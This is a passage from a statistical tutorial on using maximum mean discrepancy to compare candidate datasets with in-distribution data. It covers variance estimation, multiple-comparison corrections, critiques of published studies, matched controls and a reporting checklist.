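V_X is the variance, across the in-distribution points, of each point's average kernel value with Y minus its average with Z. V_Y is the variance, across the points of Y, of each point's average kernel value with the other points of Y minus its average with X. V_Z is the same for Z. Bounliphone and colleagues write Var(D) in an equivalent form, as the sum of the two estimates' variances minus twice their covariance. The p-value is Φ(−D/√Var(D)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Their printed formula for the p-value omits a factor of √m that their theorem requires, so implementers should check the scaling.

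A linear kernel on single numbers shows how much the covariance matters. Suppose all three distributions have variance 1, the in-distribution mean is 0, the candidates' means are 0.6 and 0.5, and each sample has 1,000 points. The true difference in squared MMD is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11. If D equals this value, the p-value depends on how the analyst handles the shared sample:

| Method | Standard error of D | p-value |
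|---|---|---|
| Include the covariance | 0.050 | 0.014 |
| Ignore the covariance | 0.070 | 0.058 |
| Use a separate half of X for each candidate | 0.086 | 0.099 |

Ignoring the covariance loses power here because both candidates lie on the same side of the in-distribution data. If their means were 0.6 and −0.5, an error in the in-distribution mean would make one candidate appear closer and the other further away. The covariance would then be negative, the correct standard error would be 0.085, and ignoring the covariance would produce too many false rejections. Splitting X is valid but wastes data, and it had less power than the joint test in simulations by Bounliphone and colleagues.

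In the invented example, the estimate for the forum posts exceeds the estimate for the phone transcripts by 0.018. The covariance is negligible because the in-distribution sample is so much larger than the set of transcripts, so the standard error of the difference is about √(0.004² + 0.010²) = 0.011, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.047. This result is doubtful because the normal approximation requires both candidates to differ from the in-distribution data, and the transcripts may not. The one-sided test also requires the analyst to have chosen the direction in advance, and anyone who chose it after seeing which estimate was larger should double the p-value.

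Bounliphone and colleagues used the test to compare 48 networks that generate images of handwritten digits, with real images as the reference. The network with more nodes produced images closer to the real ones in 450 of 576 pairs, the network with fewer nodes did so in 113, and 13 pairs were inconclusive. Likelihood on separate test images was also higher with more nodes. The two measures gave opposite results for the number of layers in the part of the network that compresses the images. By MMD, the network with fewer layers was closer in 324 pairs and the one with more layers in 231, but average likelihood was slightly higher with more layers.

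### Correcting for many comparisons

With 20 candidate sets that all match the in-distribution data, and independent tests at level 0.05, the chance of at least one false rejection is 64%. Holm's method reduces it to at most 5%:

1. Sort the K p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by K, the next by K − 1, and so on.
3. Stop at the first product above 0.05. Only the results before that point are significant.

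This works no matter how the tests depend on one another, which matters because the candidates share a reference sample. In the invented example, the products are 0.0003, 0.0002 and 0.06, so next year's questions and the forum posts still differ significantly from the in-distribution data. The correction has more effect when the analyst compares the candidates with each other. Three candidates make three pairs, and the p-value for the forum posts and phone transcripts, 0.047, is the second smallest of the three. Doubling it gives 0.094, so the order of these two sets remains unsettled.

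K must include every set the analyst examined, even those left out of the report. The number of shuffles also has to grow with K. With 100 candidates, the smallest possible p-value must be at most 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 shuffles. Intervals must also be wider. For three intervals to all cover their true values 95% of the time, each must extend 2.39 standard errors on either side instead of the usual 1.96.

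Choosing the set with the largest estimate introduces another error. If ten candidates have the same true squared MMD and equally precise, independent estimates, the largest estimate is about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. Fresh data from the chosen set give an estimate without this error.

### Repeated subsamples in a study of medical classifiers

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used MMD to compare ways of training a skin-condition classifier. One method added copies of the training images with ordinary alterations, another added synthetic images from a generative model, and a third, RandAugment, applied randomly chosen alterations. For each trained classifier, they used the 6,144 activations of its second-to-last layer and a cubic kernel to compute squared MMD between datasets. They made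 30 estimates per pair of datasets, each from samples of 300 images.

The preprint, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023), lists the average estimates:

| Datasets compared | Ordinary alterations | Synthetic images | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and out-of-distribution | 0.778 | 0.628 | 0.475 |
| Training and held-out in-distribution | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.013 |

A Mann–Whitney test was applied to the MMD estimates to check whether the training method affected them. This test ranks the values from two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. All the differences were significant at the 5% level. The test compares training methods on a fixed pair of datasets, so its p-value does not show whether the datasets themselves differ.

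The test also assumes independent values, but the samples must have overlapped. Thirty samples of 300 would require 9,000 images from each dataset to avoid overlap. The held-out in-distribution set had 1,349 images, and the larger out-of-distribution set had 6,639. Each held-out image therefore appeared in almost seven samples on average.

Drawing more subsamples can make any difference look significant without adding any data, as with the overlapping subsets behind KID scores. Suppose two classifiers give average estimates of 0.50 and 0.52, and single-subsample estimates have a standard deviation of 0.08. If we treat the estimates as independent, the difference is about one standard error with 30 subsamples per classifier and almost ten with 3,000.

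A sounder comparison would train several classifiers with each method, compute one estimate per classifier from all the images, and test those values. Ktena and colleagues trained five classifiers per method to measure accuracy. With five values in each group, the smallest possible two-sided p-value of a Mann–Whitney test is 0.008, so five classifiers per method could be enough for a significant result. This test would account for variation between training runs, but variation between samples of patients would need a separate interval.

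The change in MMD is also hard to interpret because each classifier has its own representation. Averaged over six pairs of datasets, MMD was 18.6% lower with synthetic images than with ordinary alterations, which Ktena and colleagues interpret as better alignment between the datasets. But making every activation 10% smaller would reduce the mean term by 19% and the third-moment term by 47% without improving alignment. Standardising each classifier's activations with its own in-distribution data would help to distinguish better alignment from smaller activations.

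Bias may account for much of the small values in the second row. Ktena and colleagues' printed formula includes the diagonal terms but divides by N(N − 1). If their code does the same and the kernel's offset is 1, the diagonal terms add at least 2/299, or about 0.007, to every estimate. That is more than half of 0.012 but small compared with the out-of-distribution values.

### Does a larger MMD mean worse performance?

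Ktena and colleagues found that RandAugment gave the lowest MMD between the training and out-of-distribution data, but using it alone did not improve detection of high-risk conditions out of distribution. Synthetic images improved detection despite a higher MMD. A smaller distance in a model's representation is therefore not enough to make the model more reliable.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes several methods that predict a model's performance on unlabelled data from distances in the model's feature space. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) tested this idea with an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and many distorted versions of the test images. Accuracy varied widely between sets with nearly the same distance, for both MMD and the Fréchet distance. In one case, the distance rose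 only from 87.63 to 88.35 while accuracy fell from 66.5% to 47.7%.

The relationship was closer in a study of simulated concrete. In *Neural network scaling and generalization for 3D strain fields in heterogeneous materials*, Fourel, Devianne and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how concrete deforms from the arrangement of its stones. Four networks each learned from one type of concrete, with stones that filled 20% or 40% of the volume and were either compact or elongated. They then tested each network on all four types and compared its error with the MMD between its internal features for the test and training data. They used a Gaussian kernel and expressed MMD relative to a within-distribution baseline.

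The correlations between MMD and error were 0.98, 0.99, 0.88 and 0.86, but each was calculated from only four test sets, one of which matched the network's training data. With four points and normally distributed data, the two-sided p-value of a correlation r is exactly 1 − |r|, which gives 0.02, 0.01, 0.12 and 0.14. Only the first two are below 0.05, and only the second remains significant at that level after Holm's correction for four tests.

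The errors also depended on the direction of the shift. Networks trained on concrete with 20% stones had errors of 3.07% to 4.43% on concrete with 40%, while networks trained on 40% stayed below 1.5% on concrete with 20%. In any fixed representation, MMD is the same in both directions, so it alone cannot explain this asymmetry. Fourel and colleagues acknowledge that MMD does not fully explain why the second pair of networks generalised well. They recommend it as a low-compute way to warn that an input is unlike the training data, and their results support this use better than they support using it to predict the error.

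Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, tested a robot-control model called Pi0 as it learned a series of tasks. They used the original simulated scenes and seven kinds of change to them, such as different lighting, camera angles or starting positions of the robot. The model still performed earlier tasks well in the original scenes, but its success on those tasks in the altered scenes often fell to almost zero after it learned one or two more.

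Ruiz and colleagues computed the unbiased squared MMD between the model's features in the original and altered scenes. They report that the MMD values for one kind of change correlated with those for another, with averages of 0.67 to 0.77 in four groups of tasks. The same tasks and stages of training therefore tended to have large gaps whatever had changed in the scene. These correlations do not measure whether a larger MMD goes with more failures, and Ruiz and colleagues do not report that correlation. In the two hardest groups, success on earlier tasks was mostly zero, so there were almost no differences in success for MMD to predict.

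The success rates show that visible changes can be harmless. On one group of tasks, the model succeeded 79% of the time just after learning them, 86% with different lighting and 26% with a different starting position. Each comparison used a kernel width based on the median distance in its own pooled data, so MMD values for different changes may not be on the same scale. An analyst who wants to rank candidate sets should use the same width for all of them.

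MMD may be a better guide to how easily a detector can recognise unfamiliar inputs than to how many mistakes a model makes on them. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) found that detection was harder for image sets with a smaller MMD from the training data, and extremely hard when the two sets came from different classes of the same image collection. A model can still make many mistakes on a set that is hard to detect.

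### Length, format and topic

The definition of MMD as a largest difference in means shows why distance and performance can come apart. Suppose the model's loss, a measure of its error, is a function ℓ of the representation, and ℓ belongs to the kernel's function space. The change in average loss between two datasets is then at most

‖ℓ‖ × MMD.

This is only an upper limit. If the shift does not affect the features the loss depends on, the average loss stays the same no matter how large the MMD is.

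For example, let x₁ be the length of a text and x₂ how technical its vocabulary is, both standardised, and let the loss be 0.2x₂ plus a constant. With a linear kernel, ‖ℓ‖ is 0.2. In one candidate set, the texts are two standard deviations longer. The squared MMD is 4, and the limit on the rise in loss is 0.4, but the loss does not change. In another, the vocabulary is half a standard deviation more technical. The squared MMD is only 0.25, but the loss rises by 0.1, the most the limit allows.

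Like length, format and topic can increase the MMD without making questions harder to classify. Forum posts may contain greetings, quoted replies and signatures that change every embedding. A set with more questions about one product can have a large MMD even if the model classifies them as accurately as questions about other products.

A harmful shift can still have a small MMD. If a fraction f of the items makes the model fail, failures grow in proportion to f, but squared MMD grows in proportion to f², which is much smaller when f is small. The loss may also jump at a sharp boundary in the representation that a low-degree polynomial cannot fit, so the limit above does not apply.

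The correct answers can change as well. If the company moves a feature from one product to another, the same question may belong in a different category next year. The questions and their embeddings are unchanged, so squared MMD is zero, but the model's answers are now wrong.

### Matched controls

A matched control is a dataset that shares one property with the candidate set and otherwise resembles the in-distribution data. In the invented example, the analyst could split the 4,000 in-distribution questions in half and rewrite one half in forum format, with greetings, quoted replies and signatures. Using different questions in the two halves avoids comparing a question with its own rewritten version, which would lower the estimate. The company has labelled all the texts, so it can measure accuracy too:

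| Comparison | Squared MMD |
|---|---|
| Original questions and forum posts | 0.030 |
| Original questions and rewritten questions | 0.024 |
| Rewritten questions and forum posts | 0.005 |

Suppose the model's accuracy is 92% on the original questions, 91% on the rewritten ones and 83% on the forum posts. Changing only the format produces a squared MMD of 0.024 but lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point. The squared MMD between the rewritten questions and the forum posts is only 0.005, but accuracy falls by another eight points. The company should therefore look for the cause in what forum users ask about or how they describe their problems.

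The last two squared distances add up to 0.029, not 0.030. Squared MMD values add exactly only when the two shifts are at right angles in feature space, so reporting that format "explains 80%" of the distance would be misleading.

To control for length, the analyst can select in-distribution questions with the same distribution of lengths as the forum posts and recompute MMD. The analyst should sample without replacement, because repeated items raise the unbiased estimate. If the in-distribution data contain too few long questions to match all the forum posts, the comparison should leave out the unmatched posts. The same method works for topic, by taking equal numbers of questions about each product from both sets. An analyst studying a change of topic should not match on it, since that would remove the shift.

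Controls can also test whether MMD responds to changes that affect the model's accuracy. The analyst could replace product names in some in-distribution questions with wrong ones, keeping length and format the same. If this greatly reduces accuracy but hardly changes MMD, a small MMD for a candidate set is not evidence against that kind of error.

### What to report

A report on several candidate sets should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the comparison and judge the ranking:

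- the source and size of each dataset, how the analyst removed duplicates, and whether items come in groups such as conversations;
- the representation, including the model and layer, and any centring, scaling or normalisation;
- the kernel's γ, c and p, and whether the values are unbiased estimates of squared MMD;
- the within-distribution baseline, at the same sample sizes as the real comparisons;
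- each estimate with its sign and interval, and each p-value with the number of shuffles and the unit shuffled;
- the number of sets examined and the correction for multiple tests;
- a direct test for every claim that one set is further away than another;
- the matched controls, and the model's measured performance on each set if labels are available.

The ranking should leave out any set whose position is unclear from the data. Collecting more of the company's phone transcripts would help place them. Having 1,000 transcripts instead of 100 would reduce the standard error from 0.010 to about 0.003, which would probably be enough to tell whether they are further from the in-distribution data than next year's questions are.
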